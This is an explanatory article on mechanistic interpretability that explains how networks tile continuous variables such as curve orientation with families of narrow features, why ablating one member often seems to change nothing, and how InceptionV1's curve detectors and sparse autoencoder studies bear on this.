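# Feature families that tile a continuous variable, and why removing one member rarely changes behaviour

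## How a network can represent one quantity with many narrow features

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a piece of text, into an output by passing numbers through many layers of simple units called neurons. The number a neuron produces on a given input is its activation. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of trained networks, look in these activations for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents. They can read a feature from a single neuron or from a direction, which is a fixed weighted combination of many neurons' activations.

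Some features represent a nearly yes-or-no property, such as whether a text is in Arabic. Other features represent quantities that vary continuously, such as the angle of a curve, the number of characters so far in a line, or a year. Networks often have a family of features for such a quantity, each of which responds to a short stretch of the range. Researchers usually test whether a feature matters by ablation, which means removing its contribution and checking how the output changes. Removing one member of these families usually changes the output very little. Whether this means the feature does nothing depends on how the family stores the quantity and how the researcher measured the change.

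### Three ways to store an angle

Suppose a network has to represent which way a curve in an image faces, anywhere from 0° to 360°. Chris Olah and Josh Batson mention three ways to do this in a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*.

The network could represent a curve's orientation with a unit whose activation is proportional to the angle, so that 90° gives 0.25 and 180° gives 0.5. This needs only one unit, but nearly identical curves at 359° and 1° produce activations at opposite ends of the scale. An activation of zero is also ambiguous, because it could mean a curve at 0° or no curve. And a later unit that only multiplies this activation by a weight and applies a threshold can respond to angles above 90° or below 90°, but it can't respond only to angles close to 90°.

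Two units could instead hold the sine and cosine of the angle. As the curve turns, the pair traces a circle and returns to its starting point, so the seam disappears. The pair's magnitude can also represent something else, such as how clearly the curve stands out. But sine and cosine are each negative over half of the range, and the units in many networks cannot output negative numbers.

The third option is to have about ten units, each of which responds most strongly at its own angle and stops responding as the curve turns away from it. Researchers found roughly this arrangement in the curve detectors of a real image classifier. Olah and Batson compare the contrast to neuroscientists' distinction between "variable coding", where a cell's activity tracks a variable, and "value coding", where each cell stands for particular values of it.

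The effect of ablating one unit differs across the three schemes. When a single unit encodes the angle, removing it destroys all information about the angle. In the sine and cosine scheme, removing the sine unit leaves only the cosine, which has the same value for a curve at 60° as for one at 300°, and nearly every other angle also shares its cosine with a second angle. With ten units, much of the information survives the loss of one, because its neighbours still respond to most of the curves that it responded to.

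### Tuning curves, tiles and manifolds

A plot of a feature's activation against the value of a variable is a tuning curve. Olah and Batson used a simple one in a toy model. For a curve at angle θ with strength m, the feature centred on angle φ has the activation

m · cos((φ − θ) / ℓ)

as long as |φ − θ| is at most ℓ · π/2, and zero beyond that. The number ℓ sets the width. With ℓ = 0.5, the tuning curve reaches zero at 45° on either side of its centre. Ten such features spaced 36° apart cover the whole circle, and at any angle two or three of them are active.

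A tile is a feature that responds to one limited stretch of a continuous variable, and a family of tiles covers the range. The tiles overlap, so the pattern of activity across neighbours represents the value. Animal brains use the same arrangement. A place cell in a rat's hippocampus fires only when the animal's head is in a certain region, and head direction cells, a closer match to the curve example, each respond to a range of about 100° around a preferred heading (reviewed in Barry and Burgess, 2014, *Neural Mechanisms of Self-Location*). Researchers can retrace a rat's path through a small space from the firing regions of just 40 to 50 place cells, according to *A Topological Paradigm for Hippocampal Spatial Map Formation Using Persistent Homology*.

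A family of tiles can also be described geometrically, by treating the ten activations as the coordinates of a point in ten-dimensional space. As the curve in the image rotates through a full turn, the point traces a closed loop. A feature manifold is a curve or surface that activations trace as a continuous variable changes. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, concede that the word "manifold" is "partly convention" and partly hope, because nobody yet knows whether the shapes inside real networks meet the strict mathematical definition. In practice, they mean a curved, low-dimensional structure that the activations appear to lie near.

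Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in a line. They describe the count both as ten features with different activations and as a position on one curve. They suggest that a network would use a bent curve in a handful of dimensions because giving every possible count its own perpendicular direction would take far too many dimensions, and a single straight line would not keep the counts distinct enough.

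In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah worked out what such a manifold should look like. Earlier writing on the subject, including his own, had conflated the claim that each feature is a single direction with the claim that features behave linearly. He keeps only the second claim, which means that when two features are present at once, their vectors add, and when a feature is present more intensely, its vector gets longer without changing direction.

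Each point on a manifold lies on a ray that starts at the origin (or at some fixed offset from it). The ray's direction represents meaning, and distance along it represents strength. A faint curve at 90° and a crisp one at 90° lie on the same ray at different distances, while a crisp curve at 100° lies on a nearby ray. As the strength falls, the whole manifold shrinks towards the origin.

Each ray acts as an ordinary one-dimensional feature, so a researcher who cares only about 90° curves can pick that ray and ignore the rest. But there are infinitely many rays, and none is privileged. On this view, ten tiles are ten samples from a continuous object, and ten others with their centres shifted by 18° might describe it equally well. Olah leaves open whether some manifolds have a natural set of one-dimensional features. He offers a rough test for telling a manifold from a collection of separate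 features. If a network represents "midnight on Tuesday" as lying between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence of a continuous representation. He is not at all confident that these definitions will last.

### How researchers find tiles in language models

In the curve example, each tile was a neuron. In language models, researchers often look for tiles in the residual stream instead. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one, and keeps a long vector of numbers for every token. This vector is the residual stream, which Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe as a shared channel that runs through the whole model. It starts as the token's embedding. Each component then reads from the stream, computes something and adds its result back. Because the results are added together, the output of an early component can reach any later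 one directly.

A vector of this kind is a sum of many things at once, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for splitting it up. An SAE is a small separate network that learns to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned list. Each entry on the list is a latent, and the number of latents is the dictionary size. The SAE has two parts. The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes one activation for each latent, most of which come out as zero. The decoder multiplies each latent's activation by that latent's decoder direction and adds up the results, along with a constant vector, to give a reconstruction x̂. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, write the quantity that training minimises as

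‖x − x̂‖² + λ · S(f)

where f is the list of latent activations. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. S(f) is a penalty that grows with the number of active latents or with the sum of their activations, and λ sets how much that penalty counts. Some SAEs drop the penalty and simply keep the K largest activations, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain in their primer.

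In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents on a small Qwen3 language model, aiming for 80 or 160 active latents at a time. A larger dictionary may replace one latent with several narrower ones, which is known as feature splitting. Continuous variables are especially prone to this. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs only on points on a circle, the latents divided the circle into arcs, whether the SAE had 4, 8 or 24 latents. The circle was the same each time, so the number of tiles depends as much on the SAE as on the network.

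No SAE reconstructs its input perfectly, and the leftover error x − x̂ matters for ablation because it may carry part of the quantity that the tiles carry. He et al. measure this error by the share of activation variance that the reconstruction explains, and by how much worse the language model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the original vector. They found that allowing more active latents did little to increase the variance explained but generally improved the model's predictions.

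In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons in a language model's MLP blocks, which process each token's vector separately, are as sparse a basis for features as SAE latents. A tile may therefore be a neuron or a latent, and the question about removing it is much the same in both cases.

### What ablation removes, and what the score registers

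To ablate a neuron, a researcher overwrites its activation while the network runs. To ablate a latent, the researcher changes its activation and adjusts the residual stream to match, usually leaving the reconstruction error in place. Zero-ablation replaces the original activation with zero, and mean-ablation replaces it with the feature's average activation over some set of inputs.

The choice of stand-in value matters because ablation can have two effects, which Li and Janson (2024) distinguish in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. It deletes information about the current input, as intended, but the stand-in value may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. A tile is inactive for most values of its variable, so zero is an ordinary activation for it, but its mean is not. For the tuning curve above, with ℓ = 0.5 and all angles equally common, the mean is about 16% of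 the peak, and mean-ablation would set the tile to that value even at the three quarters of angles where it should be off.

Spoofing can account for most of the measured effect of an ablation. Li and Janson ablated whole components of the language model GPT-2 small on a sentence-completion task, replacing each component's output with zero, its mean, or the constant that did the least damage. For the median component, the best constant raised the loss only 11.1% as much as zero-ablation did, and 33.0% as much as mean-ablation. These components are far larger than a single tile, so the percentages may not carry over, but the direction of the bias does. Relative to the best constant, spoofing can only make a component look more important, so it cannot explain why removing a tile seems to have no effect.

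Group ablation removes several tiles at once, or the whole subspace they span. It needs a control, because removing enough parts of a network, whichever they are, will harm it. Li and Subramani remove a chosen set of attention heads, MLP blocks and neurons, then compare the resulting accuracy with the accuracy after removing a random set of the same size and mix of parts. Only the difference between the two accuracies is evidence that the chosen set matters for the task.

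Three common measures of behaviour vary in sensitivity. The first is the probability the model gives to the right token. The second is the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over many tokens. The third is accuracy, the share of cases in which the model's top choice is right. If an ablation lowers the probability of the right token from 0.9 to 0.6, the loss on that token rises from 0.11 to 0.51, but accuracy does not change because the right token is still the top choice.

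Averaging over classes can also hide the effect of removing a unit. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed a unit that responded to beds from an image classifier that sorted pictures into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. A 23-point fall in one of 365 classes lowers the average by only about 0.06 points. Removing the five units that mattered most to a given class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28%, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%, while removing random units made a negligible difference.

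Average loss is especially likely to hide the effect of removing a tile, because each tile is active for only part of a variable's range, and the variable itself may matter only occasionally. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the entire subspace that holds the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the effect was large only where the next token was a line break. If a tile is active on one token in a thousand and removing it raises the loss on those tokens by 0.5, the average loss rises by 0.0005.

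When a researcher sets one tile to zero and the score doesn't change, there are several possible explanations. The network may not use the tile, or the tile may have a real effect that averaging hides. Neighbouring tiles that were already active may still carry the value without any adjustment by the network, which is called passive compensation. Or later layers may change their output in response and partly offset the removal, which is called downstream compensation or self-repair. An unchanged score alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

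## A worked example: removing one unit from a circle of ten

Trigonometry gives the exact effect of removing one of ten idealised units on a circle. The effect depends heavily on how far the tuning curves overlap. With wide curves, the decoded angle stays within 14.5° of the true angle, but with narrow ones, angles near the missing unit are partly or wholly lost.

### Where the discrete units come from

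Olah and Batson built the toy model in their 2023 note for Anthropic to find out why networks so often use separate units for a continuous quantity. They placed a large number of input features at equal spacing around a circle. To make each data point, they picked an angle θ and a strength m. Each feature at an angle φ close to θ received the activation m · cos((φ − θ) / ℓ), the tuning curve given earlier, and the others received zero. The formula therefore describes the data, and the network has to learn how to represent them. The network was a small autoencoder, which compresses the list of activations into fewer numbers and then reconstructs it, replacing negative outputs with zero in the last step. They varied the length scale ℓ, which sets how finely the network has to resolve positions on the circle.

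No angle is special in these data, yet discrete units emerged in training. Olah and Batson call this "emergent discretization" and suggest that it may be what researchers mean by features. They describe the results as extremely preliminary, and they saw hints that the discretisation at the smallest length scale may be an optimisation failure, meaning that training got stuck in a poor solution when a better one existed. If so, those units would reflect the training procedure more than the problem.

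Tiling is the best solution for at least one other objective. *Neuroscience-inspired online unsupervised learning algorithms* (2019) reviews networks trained so that similar inputs produce similar outputs. When the inputs lie on a circle, the optimal units have overlapping tuning curves, and as the number of units goes to infinity, each curve becomes a cosine cut off at zero. Olah and Batson's formula has the same shape, although they chose it by hand.

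Neither result determines how wide the units of a real network will be, so the calculations below use two extreme codes. Both have N = 10 units centred at 0°, 36°, 72° and so on.

### Ten broad units

In the broad code, the unit centred at φ_j has the activation

max(0, cos(θ − φ_j))

which is Olah and Batson's formula with ℓ = 1 and m = 1. Each unit responds over half the circle, and at almost every angle five of the ten are active.

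We can read out the angle by drawing an arrow for each unit, pointing at its centre and as long as its activation, and then adding up the arrows. Neuroscientists call the result a population vector. Tsytsarev, Volnova and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorial principles of sensorimotor decoding*, credit Georgopoulos and colleagues with the classic demonstration, in which the summed arrows of neurons in the motor cortex predicted the direction of a primate's arm movement. A later layer of an artificial network could easily compute the same sum, because the two coordinates of the summed arrow are weighted sums of the activations. The arithmetic here assumes that the network does this, which would need to be tested in any particular network.

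An active unit whose centre is δ degrees from the true angle has an arrow of length cos δ, with a component of cos²δ along the true direction and cos δ · sin δ sideways. Every unit has a partner on the opposite side of the circle with the same value of cos²δ, and only one of the two is active. Over all N units, cos²δ adds up to N/2, so over the active ones it adds up to N/4. The sideways components cancel, so the full sum points in the true direction with length N/4, or 2.5 for ten units.

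Now remove a unit whose centre is at an offset t from the true angle, where t is less than 90° (beyond that the unit was silent anyway). The part along the true direction falls to N/4 − cos²t, and a sideways part of cos t · sin t is left uncancelled. Dividing the second by the first and simplifying gives the error in the decoded angle:

arctan[ sin 2t / (N/2 − 1 − cos 2t) ]

The error always points away from the missing unit. With ten units, it is at most 14.5°, which occurs when the curve faces about 38° to one side of the missing unit's centre. With N units, the largest error is arcsin(2/(N − 2)), so with twenty units it would be 6.4°.

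At the missing unit's own centre, t is zero and so is the angular error. The contributions from the units on either side balance, so the decoded angle doesn't change. The length falls from 2.5 to 1.5, a loss of 40%. If length represents strength, the network now represents a fainter curve at the right angle. The inputs that activate the unit most are those at its centre, so someone who ablates it on those inputs and checks only the angle will find no effect.

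These figures are for zero-ablation. Mean-ablation would hold the unit at its average activation of about 0.32, so at its centre the length would fall by 27% instead of 40%. But the unit would also be active at angles where it should be inactive, and it would pull the decoded angle towards itself by as much as 7.3°. This is a small example of the spoofing that Li and Janson warn about.

### Ten narrow units

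In the narrow code, only the two nearest units fire. For a curve that lies x degrees past one unit's centre, on the way to the next, the two activations are

sin(36° − x) / sin 36° and sin x / sin 36°

These weights make the summed arrow point at exactly the correct angle, with length 1. When the angle is halfway between two neighbouring units, both have an activation of about 0.53.

Removing the unit at 0° has no effect on curves more than 36° away, which make up 80% of the circle. Over the other 20%, only one active unit is left, so the arrow points at that unit's centre. A curve at 18° is decoded as 36°, and the arrow is about half its proper length. A curve at 1° is also decoded as 36°, but the arrow is only 3% of its proper length. At 0° there is no arrow, because both neighbours are inactive. A curve at −1° is decoded as −36°, so turning the curve by 2°, from 1° to −1°, makes the decoded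 angle jump by 72°.

Neighbours can therefore compensate only as far as their tuning curves overlap with the missing unit's. In a code with intermediate overlap, with ℓ = 0.5 in Olah and Batson's formula, each unit responds a little past its neighbour's centre, so removing one unit leaves a third of the length at its centre. The table compares the three codes, each with ten units and one removed.

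| | Broad (ℓ = 1) | Intermediate (ℓ = 0.5) | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of angles at which the removed unit was active | 50% | 25% | 20% |
| Length lost at its centre | 40% | 67% | 100% |
| Largest error in the decoded angle | 14.5° | 27° | just under 36° |
| Mean squared error of the arrow, relative to its squared length | 4% | 5.5% | 7% |

The last row averages over the whole circle, which makes the codes look much more alike than they are. The mean squared error is the squared length of the difference between the intact arrow and the damaged one. The squared length of the arrow itself falls by an average of 16% in the broad code and 13% in the narrow one, and the average error of the decoded angle is 4.6° in the broad code and 3.6° in the narrow one. The narrow code does better on both of these measures, so a researcher with only the averages would have no reason to suspect that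 it has a hole in it.

How well a code withstands the loss of a unit depends on the width of its tuning curves relative to the spacing between them, not on width alone. *Biases in neural population codes with a few active neurons* (Keemink and van Rossum, 2025) studies a model of the cricket, which senses wind direction with four neurons spaced 90° apart. Their tuning curves are cosines cut off at a threshold. With the threshold at zero, this is the broad code with N = 4, and the formula above gives an error of 90° − t. The arrow vanishes at the missing unit's centre, just as in the narrow code, even though each unit covers half the circle. The curves fitted to real crickets are slightly wider, which leaves a little overlap.

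### Lost information and a misled readout

The readout so far uses weights designed for all ten units, and one designed for the remaining nine could do better. In the broad code, each active unit's activation equals m · cos(θ − φ_j), which gives one equation in two unknowns, the angle θ and the strength m. Two active units are enough to solve for both, and at least three are left after a removal. Without noise, removing one broad unit therefore loses no information about the angle. The error of up to 14.5° arises only because later layers apply the old weights to an incomplete set of activations.

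The narrow code does lose information. With the unit at 0° gone, a strong curve at 18° activates only the unit at 36°, to about half its maximum. A curve of half the strength at 36° produces the same pattern. Keemink and van Rossum describe a related ambiguity in intact codes with narrow tuning. If a stimulus activates only one neuron, the stimulus could lie on either side of that neuron's preferred value, and any reasonable decoder's estimates will average to the preferred value.

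A common way to test for damage is to train a probe, a small separate model that predicts a variable from a network's activations. A new probe trained on the nine remaining broad units could recover the angle perfectly, while the network's own later layers, which weren't retrained, would still get it wrong. So a probe that succeeds after an ablation shows that the information is still there, but not that the network's behaviour is unharmed.

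### Why an ablation can show nothing

Removing a unit that the network uses can leave a score unchanged for several reasons. Other units may overlap with it, the affected inputs may be rare, the decision may have enough margin to absorb the change, a parallel pathway may carry the same quantity, or later layers may compensate. These causes can occur together, but they predict different results in further experiments.

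If the units overlap in a broad code, removing one should shift the decoded angle away from it on both sides. At the unit's centre, the angle should stay the same and only the length should fall. The other units' activations should not change. Removing adjacent units together should do disproportionate damage. The worst error grows from 14.5° with one unit removed to 33° with two and 54° with three, and removing three cuts the length at the centre of the group by 92%.

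When rarity is the explanation, removing a unit has a large effect on only a few inputs, so plotting the effect against the value of the variable is more informative than averaging it. In the narrow code, the mean squared error is 7% over all angles, 35% over the angles at which the missing unit was active, and 79% within 9° of its centre, a range that covers 5% of the circle. If overlap were the explanation, the effect would stay moderate even on the worst inputs.

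A decision has slack when the evidence for it is stronger than it needs to be. Suppose a later layer only has to sort curves into those facing right, up, left or down, with 90° for each group. Removing the narrow unit at 0° does not reduce this layer's accuracy, except at the single angle of 0°. Every other affected curve is decoded as 36° or −36°, and both still count as facing right. Removing the broad unit at 0° pushes curves between about 31° and 45° on either side across a border, and accuracy falls by about 8 percentage points. Judged by accuracy alone, the narrow ablation looks harmless and the broad one damaging, although the narrow one distorted the decoded angle near 0° far more. The result also depends on where the borders lie: removing the narrow unit at 36° instead would lower accuracy by 2.5 points.

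Biological behaviour can also have this kind of slack. A leech bends away from a touch, and four of its pressure-sensitive neurons have cosine-shaped tuning curves for the touch's location. According to Tsytsarev and colleagues, the activity of these neurons locates the touch with a typical error of 3% of the body's circumference, or about 11°, but the bending is accurate only to about 8%, or 29°. An experimenter who measured only a response this coarse could easily miss a 14.5° shift in the underlying code.

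One way to detect slack is to use a measure without a threshold, which rules out accuracy. Probability is continuous, but it responds unevenly to changes in a token's logit, the raw score that a language model converts into a probability. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. They prefer the difference between the logits of the right answer and a wrong one, because components of the network contribute to it roughly additively. However, an intervention that breaks the model can lower the wrong answer's logit and so look like an improvement. Another option is to keep the threshold but choose inputs close to it, such as curves at 44° in the sorting example.

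Overlap and slack together can make an ablation result very misleading. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, analyses a network whose decision is the sign of the sum of several components' contributions. He compares ablation with patching, which replaces a component's activation with the one it has on a different input. Suppose that two components each contribute −1 on one input and +2 on another. On the first input the total is −2. Zeroing either component leaves −1, so the decision does not change. Patching in either component's value from the second input gives +1, so the decision flips. The results differ because ablation measures how large a contribution is on one input, while patching measures how much it differs between two. Khemais proves that inputs can exist on which patching any one component flips the decision but ablating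 any one does not. His model has no repair mechanism, so a null ablation result of this kind is not evidence of self-repair.

The network may compute the angle in two separate pathways and need only one of them. The most direct test is to remove the whole family of tiles. If overlap within the family was the only protection, the network should lose the angle. If it still behaves as though it had the angle, something outside the family must be supplying it.

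Patching in both directions can also reveal a second pathway. In noising, a researcher runs the network on a normal input and patches in an activation from a corrupted one to see what breaks. In denoising, the researcher runs the corrupted input and patches in a normal activation to see what recovers. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use both to sort connections into three types of logic gate. In an OR gate, either input is enough, so noising one does nothing and denoising one restores the output. In an AND gate, both inputs are necessary, so noising one breaks the output and denoising one does nothing. In an ADDER gate, the inputs add up, so both interventions have a partial effect. Chen, Yang and colleagues found that OR gates typically link backup paths for the same function.

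The units on the circle form an ADDER. If the normal curve faces 0° and the corrupted one faces 180°, patching the broad unit at 0° into the corrupted run shortens the arrow from 2.5 to 1.5 without reversing its direction. A complete second pathway would fully restore the angle. In practice the distinction is harder to draw, because both interventions need a cutoff for what counts as an effect. Chen and colleagues note that if the two cutoffs don't match, the method mislabels some ADDER connections as AND or OR. This error seems especially likely in a family of tiles with many small contributions.

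**Downstream compensation.** Removing several units together can do more damage than the separate removals added up. This can't establish that later layers compensated for the separate removals, because overlapping tiles produce the same result. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in GPT-2 small, removing a group of attention heads (components that move information between tokens) along with their documented backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate removals combined.

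Freezing the later components is a more telling experiment. The researcher records their outputs on the normal run, then ablates the unit while holding them at the recorded values. If they had been compensating, freezing them makes the damage worse, as it did when Gong and colleagues froze the backup heads. If the angle survived because of overlap alone, freezing them should not make the damage worse. It may even make the damage look smaller, because some later components pass the ablation's effect on to the output, and freezing them prevents this. Freezing components one at a time or in small groups is therefore better than freezing them all at once.

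Normalisation can offset part of the loss from an ablation. Language models repeatedly rescale the residual stream by dividing it by a number roughly proportional to its length. If an ablation makes the stream shorter, the divisor shrinks and everything that remains is amplified. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) isolated this effect by ablating a head and freezing all later components, once with the divisor also frozen and once with it free to change. Leaving it free recovered a significant part of the logit difference. In the circle of ten, if a later layer divided the broad activations by the square root of the sum of their squares, the arrow would lose about 23% of its length at the missing unit's centre instead of 40%. In a real residual stream, the correction would be much weaker because the tiles contribute only a small part of the total length, and it couldn't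 correct an error in direction.

Even when later components do change their outputs, they may not be reacting specifically to damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that these components constantly oppose a signal in proportion to its strength, and that an ablation removes what they were opposing. To test this, they reduced a signal in steps instead of deleting it. If the opposition is constant, the components' response should follow a straight line, whereas a backup that switches on only after enough damage should stay flat and then rise. In four language models judging whether statements were true, 68 of the 81 later components that the signal could reach had a reliable slope, and lines fitted at three strengths predicted the responses at strengths in between. They studied only this one task in those models, with a smaller check on GPT-2 small.

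In their framework, zero-ablating a tile for a curve at its centre is the same as patching in the tile's activation from a curve on the far side of the circle, where that activation is zero. Zero is therefore an ordinary value for the tile alone. The overall pattern is still abnormal, because in the broad code no real curve strongly activates both neighbours while leaving the unit between them inactive.

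The network may also not use the unit at all, but measurements on the intact network may not be enough to establish this. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as a component that does nothing, and that the two differ only once the component being backed up is removed. Showing convincingly that a unit is idle would therefore require a null result on a continuous measure, on inputs across the unit's whole tuning curve, and again with its neighbours and any parallel pathway removed.

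## Curve detectors in the image classifier InceptionV1

The circle of ten units has a real counterpart in InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. The network is convolutional, meaning it applies the same neurons at every position in a grid over the image. In layer mixed3b (3b for short), ten neurons respond to curved edges, each most strongly to curves that face a particular way.

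The curve detectors are probably the best-understood neurons in InceptionV1. Unlike the idealised units, they are unevenly spaced and have jagged tuning curves, and other neurons carry some of the same information. No published experiment seems to have removed a single curve detector and measured the effect on the classifier's behaviour, so for now any prediction of that effect has to come from the tuning curves.

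### Evidence that the neurons detect curves

The curve detectors became well known through the Circuits project, in which researchers at OpenAI tried to reverse-engineer InceptionV1. *Zoom In*, by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, introduced the project's central idea that people can find meaningful algorithms by studying the connections between neurons. The network learned to detect curves even though it was trained only to classify whole photographs.

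The Circuits researchers examined one neuron, 3b:379, in detail. It fired on only 11% of the image patches they tested, and its average value across all the patches was about −200 before negative values were set to zero. Its positive activations followed an exponential distribution, so most were weak and stronger ones were increasingly rare.

One of the researchers sorted more than 800 patches by hand into four groups: curves facing roughly the neuron's preferred direction, imperfect curves, curves facing more than 45° away from it, and patches with no curve. The sample took a fixed number of patches from each band of activation, so it included many of the rare patches that activate the neuron strongly. The groups separated cleanly by activation, with well-aligned curves producing the strongest activations, straight lines and shapeless patches near zero, and curves facing more than 45° away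 producing the most negative values.

Because the neuron rarely fires strongly, most patches that make it fire at all are not obvious curves. The researchers therefore weighted each level of activation by how often it occurs, which gives that level's share of the neuron's total output. Curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of this output. The researchers attribute the rest to labelling errors and to misfires on noisy images. When they traced which parts of the patches had excited the neuron, they found faint curves in many of the patches labelled as unrelated to curves. But ablation removes all of the neuron's output, including the 45% from patches not labelled as curves or imperfect curves, so a change in the classifier's answer would not necessarily come from losing the neuron's response to curves.

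The researchers rotated images and recorded every neuron's activation to check that the ten neurons detect the same shape at different angles. Each neuron's activation formed a bell curve around its own angle, and as one neuron stopped firing another started. They also drew artificial curves so that they could set the angle and radius exactly. Some of these drawings activated neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average on real images. Colour and brightness made little difference. Neurons responded less to sharp corners than to curves, and their response grew as the researchers rounded the corners.

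The drawings also showed that a neuron's tuning curve changes with the radius of the drawn curve and is not smooth. A tight curve contains more directions than a shallow one, so it excites a neuron over a wider range of angles. Barely visible changes in angle or radius sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations, which is why the researchers describe the neurons as fragile.

Even so, we can estimate the typical width. Some patches that left 3b:379 close to its firing threshold contained curves about 45° from its preferred angle. This matches the intermediate code in the worked example (ℓ = 0.5), where each tuning curve reaches zero at 45°.

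Neuron 3b:379 can have a low activation even when the curve it detects is present. *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) traced the positive and negative contributions to the neuron separately. Plain patches of colour neither excited nor inhibited it. In other images, a curve in one place excited it while a curve elsewhere inhibited it, and the two contributions partly cancelled. Both kinds of image can leave the neuron inactive, in which case ablating it changes nothing.

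### Ten rotated copies of one circuit

*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) explains how the network builds these neurons from earlier layers. Rohin Shah summarises the steps in the *Alignment Newsletter*. The network starts with Gabor filters, which respond to edges at a particular angle in a small part of the image. These feed rough line detectors, which feed better line detectors and early curve detectors. The neurons in 3b combine the lines and early curves. At each step, a neuron has positive weights to detectors for the pieces that lie along its shape. A neuron for an arch, for example, would be excited by upward-sloping lines on the left, flat ones at the top and downward-sloping ones on the right.

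The ten neurons use roughly the same pattern of weights, rotated to different angles. Many of the neurons that feed into them also come in rotated copies. Someone who understands one copy mostly understands the others, and Shah estimates that this reduces the work about fifty-fold.

Cammarata and colleagues tested their account by building the circuit themselves. One of them chose the weights by hand for a circuit with around 50,000 parameters, without looking at the values in the trained network. They report that the resulting artificial neurons approximate the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. The artificial neurons work less well on varied colours and textures, so some of the trained weights presumably handle those. This is strong evidence about how the network computes a curve's angle, but much weaker evidence about how later layers use it, because the comparison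 covers only the activations of the curve neurons.

Each of the ten curve neurons in 3b computes its value from the layer below, and they have no connections among themselves. Removing one therefore cannot change the activations of the other nine on the same image. Any information about the angle that remains in 3b was already carried by the other neurons, which is passive compensation. Only later layers could adjust to the loss.

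### Gaps in the circle

The ten neurons' preferred orientations are not evenly spaced. The Circuits researchers plotted the neurons' tuning curves around a circle, with distance from the centre showing how strongly a neuron responds to a curve at that angle. The plot has ten petal-shaped peaks, with two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. Strictly speaking, the ten neurons alone cover the orientations only patchily, although the researchers had described the family as spanning all of them.

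"Double curve" neurons, which respond to curves at two very different angles, provide part of the missing coverage. A double-curve neuron cannot fill a gap by itself, because its activation doesn't indicate which of the two angles is present. Later layers would have to combine it with other neurons to distinguish the two angles.

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for the rest of the family. InceptionV1 divides layers such as 3b into parallel branches that process areas of different sizes, and the curve neurons are concentrated in the branch with 5×5 filters. Gorton trained an SAE on that branch, with eight times as many latents as the branch has neurons, and tested the latents on artificial curves like those in the original study. Some latents closely matched the known neurons. Others responded to curves at orientations that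 no single neuron was tuned to.

The network had therefore been representing those angles with combinations of neurons that each have other functions too. This is called superposition, and it lets a network represent more features than it has neurons.

Gorton also examined the double-curve neuron 3b:359. The SAE split it mainly into three latents, one for each of its two curves and one that responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third latent was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with a higher sparsity penalty. As the penalty increased, the maximum activation of the double-curve latent fell and the maximum activations of the single-curve latents rose.

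This fits the idea that 3b:359 carries two separate features. But the penalty itself favours this outcome, since it can be smaller when one strongly active latent describes a curve than when two latents do. The trend comes from three SAEs and one neuron, and it doesn't show whether later layers treat the two curves separately.

In a later appendix, Gorton reports training an SAE on all the branches of 3b together. Curve latents were among those most concentrated in the 5×5 branch, but even the most concentrated latent had only about 80% of its positive weight there, so neurons outside the branch also seem to carry a little information about curves. Removing all ten curve neurons would therefore remove most, but probably not all, of what the network represents about a curve's angle at this layer.

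The gaps are a kind of natural ablation, since the trained network has no dedicated neuron at some angles but still represents them. It might not handle a new gap as well, because training arranged the other neurons around the existing gaps.

### Ten detectors or one loop?

Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, studied all of 3b with a group crosscoder, a method designed to find features that are rotated or mirrored copies of each other. Gorton ran InceptionV1 on 32 versions of each image, made from 16 rotations and their mirror images. The crosscoder resembles an SAE, but it received only the activations for the original image and had to predict the activations for all 32 versions.

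Each latent's decoder direction therefore has 32 parts, one for each version of the image. The pattern across these parts repeats only after the image turns 360° for curve latents, but after 180° for a line latent, as we would expect from the shapes.

Gorton found that the latents also formed clusters that largely matched the feature families researchers had earlier identified by eye. An ordinary SAE gave much fuzzier boundaries between families. The clustering is partly built into the method, because Gorton counted two latents as similar if any rotation or reflection made them match, so curve latents at different angles were bound to end up close together. The separation of curves from other shapes is more informative. Gorton also mentions evidence, posted elsewhere, that the curve latents lie on a manifold.

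*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports a similar family in a very different kind of image model, a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and exchanges information between them. The family consists of SAE latents in the second layer. Each responds to curves at a specific angle, and together they span the full range. This supports the idea that image models tend to represent the angle of a curve. It is weaker evidence that they represent it with tiles, since Michaud and colleagues found that an SAE can cut even a uniform circle into arcs. The tiles in InceptionV1 are individual neurons, so an SAE did not create them.

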